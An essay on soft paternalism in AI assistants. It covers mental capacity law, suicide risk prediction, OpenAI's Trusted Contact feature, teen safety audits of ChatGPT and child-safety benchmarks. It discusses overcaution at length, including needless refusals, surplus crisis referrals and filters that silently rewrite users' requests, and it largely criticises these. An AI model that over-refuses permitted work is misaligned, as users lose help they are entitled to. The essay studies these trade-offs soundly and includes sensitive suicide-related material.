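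Feinberg explains how an onlooker might recognize that a person in crisis is not choosing freely. Upset people may behave just as they would if they were calm, so their mood proves little by itself. But if an act is plainly self-damaging and calm people hardly ever choose it, an onlooker has statistical grounds to doubt that the choice is free. Feinberg imagines a man about to chop off his own hand with an ax. A police officer may stop him by force, and a tribunal should then find out whether he is calm, competent and free. The stronger the presumption that he is not, the stricter the evidence needed to overturn it, but it must always be possible to overturn. Feinberg applies the same presumption to a patient who asks a doctor for a drug because it is harmful. If the patient convinced an impartial panel that the choice was voluntary, the state could not interfere.

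Many people will find that last step hard to accept, and a hard paternalist would reject it. Both sides might accept Dworkin's argument that rational people would agree in advance to a delay before suicide. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, Dworkin extends this argument to finding out whether the person is depressed and trying to cure the depression.

That argument supports a pause, and an assistant can create one mildly by not saying how much of a drug is dangerous. Dworkin also describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and doubts whether she limits her husband's liberty at all. Withholding the dose is much like hiding the pills, and it interferes far less than an officer grabbing someone's arm.

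### The Mental Capacity Act, step by step

England and Wales have a statutory procedure for deciding whether a person can make a particular decision. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 generally gives powers over people aged 16 and over, so a 16-year-old starts with the same presumption as a 35-year-old. An assessor would work through it roughly as follows:

1. Presume that the person has capacity. Anyone who disagrees has to show that incapacity is more likely than not, according to section 2 of the Act, which the Legal Action Group reproduces.
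2. Help the person decide. Nobody counts as unable to decide until others have taken "all practicable steps" to help them. The official notes on the Act's principles suggest finding a comfortable setting or bringing in an expert who can help the person express their views.
3. Allow unwise decisions. A bad choice does not by itself prove incapacity.
4. Test how the person decides. They lack the ability if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Failing any one part is enough, provided the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.
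5. If the person fails, act in their best interests, and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

The student could easily pass three parts of the test by understanding that people often feel differently after a crisis, remembering this ten minutes later and saying clearly what they want. They are most likely to fail at weighing that information, because a person without hope may know that things could improve but give the possibility no weight.

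An assistant can provide some of the help the Act requires. It can use short sentences, ask one thing at a time and suggest putting off any decision until a friend arrives. Waiting may be enough, since a lack of capacity can be temporary, as Coventry City Council notes in a guide to the Act.

The Act is harder to apply than this list suggests. Its main code of practice was written in 2007 and is out of date in significant ways, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) covers misunderstandings of the Act in mental health care and legal gaps for people who arrive at emergency departments in a mental health crisis.

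English law also allows doctors to detain a patient under the Mental Health Act because of a mental disorder and the risk it creates, even if the patient has capacity. This goes beyond soft paternalism, but doctors must follow formal procedures and are bound by professional duties. A software company has no such procedures or duties, and it should not adopt the looser standard without them.

### How often patients lack capacity

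In 2008 the psychiatrist Gareth Owen and colleagues published a study of 338 adults admitted one after another to three psychiatric wards in London. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers assessed them within eight days of admission, typically after two, and found that 60 percent lacked the capacity to make decisions. The figure was 97 percent for patients with mania and 81 percent for those with schizophrenia.

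King's College London's *New study into decision-making capacity in patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (2008) found that 40 percent of patients ill enough to be in a psychiatric hospital could still decide about their treatment. Over a third of those who lacked capacity were being treated outside the law that allows detention based on risk, so legal detention was a poor guide to who could decide.

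About a month after admission, the researchers interviewed 94 of the patients who had lacked capacity. Thirty-five had regained it, and 29 of these said that the right decisions had been made on their behalf. Some may have said so hoping to go home sooner, but the result somewhat supports the idea that people would agree to a temporary override. Of the patients who had not regained capacity, 49 could answer, and only 20 of them endorsed the decisions.

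Other studies have found lower rates of incapacity. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* describes a review of 37 studies in which a median of 29 percent of psychiatric patients could not make treatment decisions. The rate also depends on whom doctors choose to assess. In *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, patients lacked capacity in 53 percent of the assessed admissions for depression and neurotic disorders, but staff had recorded an assessment in only 6.5 percent of such admissions. They presumably picked patients whose capacity they already doubted.

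The evidence on suicidal patients is thinner. *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 60 people in French hospitals who were depressed but not psychotic. By standard cut-off scores, 60 percent had impaired understanding, 53 percent impaired reasoning and 30 percent impaired appreciation of how the facts applied to them. The 33 who had ever attempted suicide had a median reasoning score of 4 out of 8, compared with 7 for the others. They were also more severely depressed, but a past attempt was still associated with worse appreciation and reasoning after the researchers adjusted for that.

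Despite the paper's title, Olié and colleagues compared people by whether they had ever attempted suicide, which may have been years earlier. Nobody in these studies was assessed at home while typing to an assistant. The student is probably less ill than most psychiatric inpatients but may be in a more acute crisis than a patient who has had two days of care. The studies make it a serious possibility that the student lacks capacity tonight, but they don't justify assuming so.

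### Why neither distress nor danger proves incapacity

A person whose partner has just left has good reason to be miserable. They may cry, sleep badly and write angry messages but still understand their situation well. Under the Act, their distress matters only if it stops them from understanding, retaining or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating their decision.

Professionals can mistake a patient's disagreement for a lack of capacity. *Tensions between policy and practice* describes observations of assessments for compulsory admission. The practitioners all agreed on a voluntary admission in only one case, and they described that patient, who was willing to come in, as having capacity. The other patients had refused admission or asked to leave, and whenever practitioners recommended detention, they described the patient as unable to understand the illness or the need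 for treatment. Some of those judgments may have been right, but an assistant would make the same mistake if it took "I don't want to call a crisis line" as evidence that the user lacked the capacity to decide.

Danger is separate from capacity and very hard to predict. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, conclude that neither clinicians nor AI can usefully predict which individuals will die by suicide. In one analysis of 37 studies, 5.5 percent of the psychiatric patients rated as high-risk died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. Of the patients who died by suicide, 44 percent had not been rated as high-risk.

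Suicide is hard to predict mainly because it is rare. Teismann and colleagues quote a calculation for a hypothetical test that correctly identifies 99 percent of the people who will die by suicide and 99 percent of those who will not. In the United States, about 13 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. The test would flag nearly all 13, along with about 1,000 others, so only 1.3 percent of the people it flagged would die by suicide. The share of false alarms is even higher when the prediction covers a shorter period. For patients just discharged from psychiatric hospitals, Teismann and colleagues estimate 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day.

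These figures undermine any policy of scoring users for risk and restricting those with high scores, but not a response to what the student has written. Doctors examine everyone with chest pain without first predicting who will die. Teismann and colleagues describe a similar principle for suicide, under which a serious and plausible threat justifies care in proportion to its severity. An assistant can ask the student whether they are thinking of suicide without predicting what they will do or finding that they lack capacity.

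Stronger measures need more justification. The psychiatrists Matthew Large and Christopher Ryan have proposed that clinicians should coerce patients only when the patients lack capacity, however high the risk appears. Teismann and colleagues see the appeal of a clear rule but warn that hopelessness, tunnel vision and extreme mental pain make capacity difficult to judge. I think the rule is right for anything as intrusive as sending police to an adult's home, except that in an emergency there may be no time to assess capacity first. Mill's officer is in that situation, which justifies acting only until someone can assess the person's capacity.

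### Choosing a contact in advance

OpenAI introduced a different approach in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult decide, while well, who should hear about a crisis. It works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. Software looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
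3. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
5. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message giving the general reason and asking them to check in.

The message contains no transcript or details of the chat. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human reviewers under this feature only after the user has been told that the contact may hear about it. OpenAI calls such serious situations "rare," but its announcement gives no figure for how often users discuss suicide. Even an event that happened to one user in 10,000 would involve 10,000 people on a service with 100 million users.

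heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* describes the feature as an extension of the alerts for minors, and notes that lawsuits over chatbots increasingly involve adults. The important difference is consent. Alerts about a linked teenager are on by default and go to a parent. An adult who does nothing has no contact at all, and one who signs up chooses the person and can change their mind.

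Because the user agrees beforehand, an alert is barely paternalistic, even if the user objects when it is sent. It resembles Odysseus's order that his crew keep him tied to the mast, except that a ChatGPT user can remove the contact at any time. A company could let users opt for a one-day delay before a removal takes effect. But a user who discovers that the partner they named is dangerous would need to remove them immediately, so the current rule is the safer default.

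The feature will also miss many people. Some will never sign up, and the loneliest may have nobody to name. It isn't available in shared workspaces such as ChatGPT Edu, so a student using a college account would have no contact there. The contact may also be asleep. OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature as an emergency service. An assistant should offer a crisis line whether or not the user has a contact.

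### What to withhold, and for how long

The assistant should withhold only what could help the student hurt themselves, which here is how many pills would be dangerous. It can say so openly: "I'm not going to give you a number tonight, because I'm worried about you. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" It should offer a crisis line and ask whether anyone could come over or keep the pills until tomorrow. If the student has already taken pills, it should tell them to call emergency services at once.

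Suppose the student then writes, "Fine. Can you at least fix this spreadsheet formula? My report is due at nine." The assistant should fix it. The student's ability to weigh reasons for living is a poor guide to their ability to decide whether they want a working formula. In *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018) studied inpatients with psychosis, whose capacity to decide about treatment could similarly differ from their capacity to decide about joining research. Refusing would also add a missed deadline to a terrible night. The assistant can return the formula and briefly ask again whether the student is safe. It should also supply the rest of the algebra answers, with the same brief check.

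Some requests that look unrelated to the crisis are connected to it. If the student asks for a resignation letter, the crisis may be driving the decision to resign, as it was for Schapiro's depressed friend. The assistant can write the letter and suggest waiting a few days before sending it. A request for farewell messages to the family is part of the crisis, and the assistant should respond to it as such.

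The pause must end at some point, because Feinberg's presumption must be open to rebuttal. But "I'm fine now," typed two minutes later, is weak evidence against it. Teismann and colleagues point out that suicidal thoughts can change quickly in intensity, so an assessment is soon out of date. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't treat the student as fragile a month later. A sensible rule would keep the restriction for the rest of the conversation and about a day afterward, then drop it unless the student says something new that suggests danger. That length is a guess that a company should test. If the student has an innocent reason for asking, such as a smudged label, a pharmacist can answer tonight and hear how the student sounds.

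Direct instructions for suicide are different because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse them whenever anyone asks, not only during a crisis. This standing refusal is justified if it stays narrow, though a strict soft paternalist might object that a user who could satisfy Feinberg's panel has a right to proceed. A chat has no such panel, a mistake would be irreversible, and a right to proceed doesn't oblige anyone to help. The refusal should not stop a nurse from asking about overdose treatment or a bereaved parent from asking how a child died.

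### Objections from text, silence and disability rights

Critics can fairly doubt that an assistant could ever judge capacity from a few typed lines. Owen's team used interviews, and trained practitioners still seem to confuse incapacity with disagreement. Tone can also mislead, since "This spreadsheet makes me want to die" may be a joke and a calm, polite question about pills may be serious. The best answer is that the assistant doesn't need to judge the student's capacity to ask a question, offer help and hold back one fact for a day. If it has misread the message, the student loses very little. The objection is much stronger against locking an account or calling the police.

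An override can also discourage people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues report that 50 to 60 percent of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior never tell others about them, although many suicidal patients want to talk about them in detail. If the assistant gives a user a hotline number and ends the conversation, the user will probably not mention suicidal thoughts next time. The assistant should therefore keep talking after offering the number. It may also help to explain in advance when anyone else might hear about a conversation. This seemed to help with the California teenagers who listened to a recorded doctor, but whether it works for adults using chatbots is unknown.

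The most far-reaching objection comes from disability rights. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. *"Shock tactics", ethics, and fear*, an essay on electroconvulsive therapy, reports that the committee monitoring the treaty has called for an end to all involuntary treatment. On this view, the functional test in the English Act is part of the problem because its main use is to take decisions away from people with mental illness, and the state should instead give people the support they need to make their own decisions.

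The essay replies that some patients with life-threatening depression cannot give informed consent, and that withholding treatment from them for that reason would be unethical. This is persuasive for a patient who is close to death and unable to weigh a decision. But the objection still means that an assistant that remembers a user's bipolar disorder should not demand more proof of capacity from them than from anyone else who sends the same message. Trusted Contact fits Article 12 fairly well, since the user chooses the support and who gives it.

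### The same alarm at thirty and at eighty

Designers may be tempted to take a similar shortcut with older people. The Oxford Uehiro blog's *Paternalistic AI* asks readers to imagine being thirty and taking a long bath after a hard day. Sensors alert the family, and when the bather later pours a glass of wine, a digital assistant threatens to tell the doctor. Most people would find this intolerable, but many would think it sensible if the bather were eighty. The post blames stereotypes of older people as likable but forgetful and frail, which lead others to pity them and then take over.

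Even a relevant diagnosis is an imperfect guide to capacity. In the study of recorded capacity assessments, 82 percent of assessed patients with organic or developmental disorders, a group that includes dementia, lacked capacity. Staff had reason to assess these patients, yet nearly one in five were not found to lack it. Being 80 is a far weaker sign of incapacity than such a diagnosis.

A presumption about 9-year-olds is easier to defend, because few of them can plan their own education and the restriction ends as they grow up. By Franklin-Hall's reasoning, a restriction on an 80-year-old interrupts a life already under way and may never end. If an 80-year-old sends the evening student's message about the pills, the assistant should ask the same question, withhold the same number and fix the same spreadsheet.

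## Testing whether the policy protects without overreaching

After a company sets its rules, it still has to find out how they affect users. An assistant can fail a 15-year-old by overlooking an emergency or by treating an ordinary question as one. So far, testers have mostly looked for missed emergencies and harmful answers.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), published in October, gives ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk," for everyone under 18. The institute is a branch of Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children's use of media. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, mostly from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. They sent about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August and half after, repeating the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts to see what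 had changed.

To test support in a crisis, three child and adolescent psychiatrists first read 390 mental-health prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
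| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26 percent of the warranted referrals, compared with 23 percent before. That difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The 10-point fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, since it is a little over twice the standard error if the prompts are independent. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the change varied by topic. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent for depression and from 88 to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 percent for substance use.

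OpenAI disputes these findings, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). The company says larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 over the period. But a higher count doesn't show that the hotlines reached the teenagers who needed them. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. A teenager who gets a crisis referral after asking about trouble concentrating may ignore the next one.

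To test parental alerts, the testers set up more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, and no alerts arrived. The wider testing ran for weeks and produced four alerts, one of which came three days after the first disclosure. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

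OpenAI objects that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, a process it told the institute takes about three hours. Some of the links were older than that, but the institute does not say how many, so it is hard to tell how much of the result still holds. Four alerts are also too few to show what triggers one. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts during a bad evening may get no warning that night.

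The homework results are clearer. With Study Mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91 percent of runs, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment in all 80. Before the launch, it had completed about 80 percent. Students could also ask for the answer within Study Mode and leave a parent's scheduled Study Hours in seconds without the parent's agreement. OpenAI told Fried it had designed Study Hours to be flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers.

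The institute counts these exits as failures and wants OpenAI to remove the answer option from Study Mode. Whether they are failures depends on the policy's purpose. If a 15-year-old should be able to decline a lesson in one message, a reminder followed by ten answers is the right result. The exits are failures if the child is 9, or if a parent believed that children couldn't bypass Study Hours. OpenAI's help page describes the setting accurately, but parents may not read it.

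Testers also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, they mentioned middle school and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. OpenAI says its age prediction deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which it adds some weaker protections. The test was too short to rule out a later switch, but it shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after telling the assistant their age.

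### Funding, limits and the call to remove access

Philanthropies and technology companies, including makers of products it tests, fund the institute. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI. The group also advised OpenAI on teen safety policies released in March. The institute says it keeps full editorial control. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but not influence the ratings. A harsh verdict on a funder is some evidence of independence, although a group that campaigns for stricter rules also has a reason to look for faults.

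The institute acknowledges that, because it tested before and after the launch, it cannot separate the effects of the teen version from those of any change in the underlying model. It also acknowledges that it did not test voice conversations or image generation, ran every test from the San Francisco Bay Area, and did not calculate how often its raters agreed with each other.

Its main recommendation is that OpenAI keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work. That would be a very strong override, since a 17-year-old would lose algebra help because of failures in crisis support. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping these users, but the institute bases its overall rating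 on how severe and how likely each harm is, so the rating leaves out what those teenagers would lose.

### How child-safety benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models and repeat the test after an update. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, 100 for children aged 7 to 12 and 100 for teenagers aged 13 to 17. Many are adapted from tests for adults. Human raters marked each response as safe or harmful and scored it from 0, a firm refusal with an explanation, to 5, active encouragement of the harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced by newer models, gave safe responses about 95 percent of the time, and the small open model Mistral-7B did so about 72 percent of the time.

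The results by age are of limited use. Every model scored two to three points lower on the teenage prompts at classifying responses as harmful, but these scores measure labeling accuracy, not how often a model answered safely. The prompts also differed between the age groups, with 38 about illegal activities in the younger set and 30 about mental health or overreliance in the teenage set, so any gap could come from the subject. And since every prompt is designed to elicit a harmful response, a model that refused everything with a kind explanation would get a perfect score.

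Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, come closer to measuring the effect of age. They wrote 500 questions for children aged 7 to 11, including 50 harmless ones, and gave 13 models three versions of each. In the first, nothing suggests that the user is a child. In the second, the wording implies it, and in the third, an instruction tells the model that the user is 7 to 11. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, among them safe content, suitable language and emotional support. Compared with the first version, scores were on average 0.89 points higher when the wording implied a child and 1.67 points higher when the instruction gave the age.

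Part of that gain comes from the scoring. The judge scores every answer by how well it suits a child of 7 to 11, so a reply that would serve the 35-year-old well loses points even when nothing in the question suggests that a child is asking. The benchmark shows that models can adapt once they know the user's age, but it doesn't show whether they adapt too much, and it has no results for teenagers.

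It treats a bare refusal as a failure. When models had no indication of the user's age, they refused without adequate guidance in 84 percent of their answers on self-harm. Arif and colleagues found that quality fell in longer conversations mainly because models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, not because they let more harmful content through.

In *SaplingGuard*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) test a filter for teenagers that sits in front of a chatbot. One part of the filter builds a profile of the user, another checks for risks, and a third rewrites risky requests before they reach the chatbot. The team ran 276 three-turn conversations that begin innocently and become risky, and scored each reply from −2 to +2. On average across nine models, the filter cut the share of harmful replies from 17.1 to 5.3 percent. The ten teenage profiles in the test differ in age, but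 the main results are not separated by age. When the filter rewrites a request, the teenager may not know that the chatbot is answering a different question, which makes this override less honest than an open refusal.

Choosing a policy by its harm rate alone can favor a less helpful one. In a side experiment on one model, Tan and colleagues replaced the rewriting step with a fixed safety instruction. Harmful replies fell further, from 5.3 to 4.5 percent, but the average score also fell, from 1.02 to 0.90, because fewer replies combined a clear correction with useful advice.

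### Harm from someone else

Suppose the 9-year-old asks for the ten answers and adds that Dad gets angry about mistakes and that their arm still hurts. A model could explain the puzzles perfectly and pass most safety tests. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, looked for a category covering such a message in 17 sets of safety rules and benchmarks. None of the 144 categories they could classify covers a child disclosing harm by another person. Of these categories, 104 concern what the model produces, 25 what the user intends and 15 the user's own situation.

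They then sent five invented disclosures to six chatbots. All six recognized the danger when a child reported that a friend was being abused. But none of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend, such as "Can you tell me more about that?" The test was small, and the two researchers scored the replies themselves and initially agreed on 24 of the 30.

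Egal and Taskin warn that a more sensitive detector would flag thousands of ordinary complaints about parents, that existing flags mostly lead to blocking or refusal, and that the obvious person to notify may be the one causing the harm. Asking the user an open question avoids most of these problems because the assistant withholds nothing and tells nobody, so it is reasonable for a test to require one even when the evidence is slight.

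### OpenAI's own evaluations

When OpenAI launched the teen version, it promised to include under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Torney and Radesky welcomed the promise but wanted to know how often alerts fail and how long they take. According to the institute's October assessment, OpenAI had published no feature-level safety data that would let a parent or school check its claims.

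OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model applies age-appropriate boundaries "more consistently for users under 18" than its predecessor. Consistency is useful, but a model can consistently apply a boundary that is too strict or too loose. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. It is right to measure both together, and OpenAI should publish both figures for each age group.

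OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduced the policies that Common Sense Media advised on, warns that vague rules can lead to "overly broad filtering." The policies cover six areas, which include graphic violence and dangerous challenges but not homework.

### What parents want, and what nobody asked children

Someone has to decide which responses are right, and parents are an obvious group to ask. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 invented exchanges. In one, a child asks how to get perfect scores and never make a mistake in class, and in another, how to open a door without a key.

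Few parents simply wanted the chatbot to refuse more often. Nineteen wanted it to correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining a risk, and 17 wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support. Sixteen wanted it to send the child to a parent or another source of help. Fourteen wanted it to refuse or remove something, but only six of them asked for a refusal with an explanation. When the chatbot declined to help with the locked door, one parent thought the chatbot seemed broken, since a child may just have lost a key. Most parents preferred alerts about worrying activity to constant monitoring.

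The sample is small, and the researchers chose exchanges that had divided an earlier group of parents, so the counts do not show how common these views are. Driscoll and colleagues also did not ask any children. They say some exchanges were too sensitive to show to children, and they leave children's participation to later work. That is a good reason not to show a 9-year-old a request for nude pictures, but it does not seem to justify leaving out 15-year-olds when the topic is perfect scores.

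The benchmarks have the same gap. Arif and colleagues based their questions on online posts by parents, teachers and childcare workers, and used an AI model to play the child in longer conversations. Children might judge some responses very differently than adults would. For example, a teenager might close the app when a chatbot suggests "talk to your mom", even though a parent may see the suggestion as harmless.

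### A test that counts both mistakes

The table compares what these tests count.

| Test | Ages | Harmful answers or missing help | Unneeded protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 13–17 | Yes | Surplus crisis referrals |
| Jiao and colleagues | 7–12 and 13–17 | Yes | No |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | Yes | Partly, through refusals without guidance |
| Tan and colleagues | Teenagers | Yes | No, though bland replies score lower |
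| Egal and Taskin | Children in general | Yes | No |

A balanced test would work as follows:

1. Researchers write several hundred realistic requests, most of them harmless. They include the ten algebra answers, a question about contraception and a stated plan for suicide.
2. Before anyone sees a response, a panel of clinicians, teachers, parents and young people sets the mildest and strongest acceptable response to each request at each age.
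3. Researchers send each request in identical words with a stated age of 9, 13, 16 or 35, and once with no age. They repeat this several times, because a model's answers vary.
4. Raters who cannot see the stated age record what the assistant did, from giving a plain answer to telling a third party.
5. Researchers count a response as under-protection if it is milder than the panel's range and as over-protection if it is stronger. They publish both rates for every age.

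For the algebra request, the panel might accept anything from skippable guided steps to a short lock for the 9-year-old, but nothing stronger than a caution for the 35-year-old. Extra versions of the request could add evidence of capacity, such as "I've already solved forty of these this week." If an assistant gives the same lesson to a 13-year-old who includes that evidence and one who doesn't, it is responding to age alone. The institute has already tried part of this test by comparing accounts of 13- and 17-year-olds, and could not detect a meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated them.

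Scoring replies cannot show what happens to users afterward. Researchers could compare homework policies in a randomized trial that ends with an exam taken without AI, and check how many students had switched to another app. They should also measure whether students bring worries to the assistant, a parent or a counselor. Every version of the assistant would have to offer a crisis line, because nobody should withhold crisis support for an experiment.

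In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Two policies each serve a group of teenagers that includes 100 with a serious problem.

| Invented result | Strict policy | Light policy |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who tell the assistant about their problem | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Share of those who get suitable help | 95% | 85% |
| Teenagers who get suitable help | 57 | 68 |
| Harmless requests overridden | 200 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
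| Average score on a later algebra exam | 66 | 68 |

The strict policy helps 11 fewer teenagers than the light one, because many have learned from needless refusals not to ask. An ordinary safety test would miss this and make the strict policy look safer, since it would show only that the strict policy fails 5 percent of teenagers who disclose a problem and the light one 15 percent. The strict policy also does slightly worse on learning, perhaps because some students have left for an app that just gives answers.

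The result depends on how many teenagers stop confiding in the strict assistant. If 72 of the 100 still told it about their problem, it would help slightly more of them than the light one would, and the company would have to weigh that against the extra refusals and lower exam scores. No published test measures how many teenagers stop confiding in a stricter chatbot, so a company that tightens its rules has to guess.

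The company may be able to combine the two policies. If needless refusals are what drive teenagers away, it could keep the strict policy's response to serious problems but stop overriding harmless requests. If 80 teenagers confided and 95 percent of them got suitable help, that would be 76 teenagers helped.
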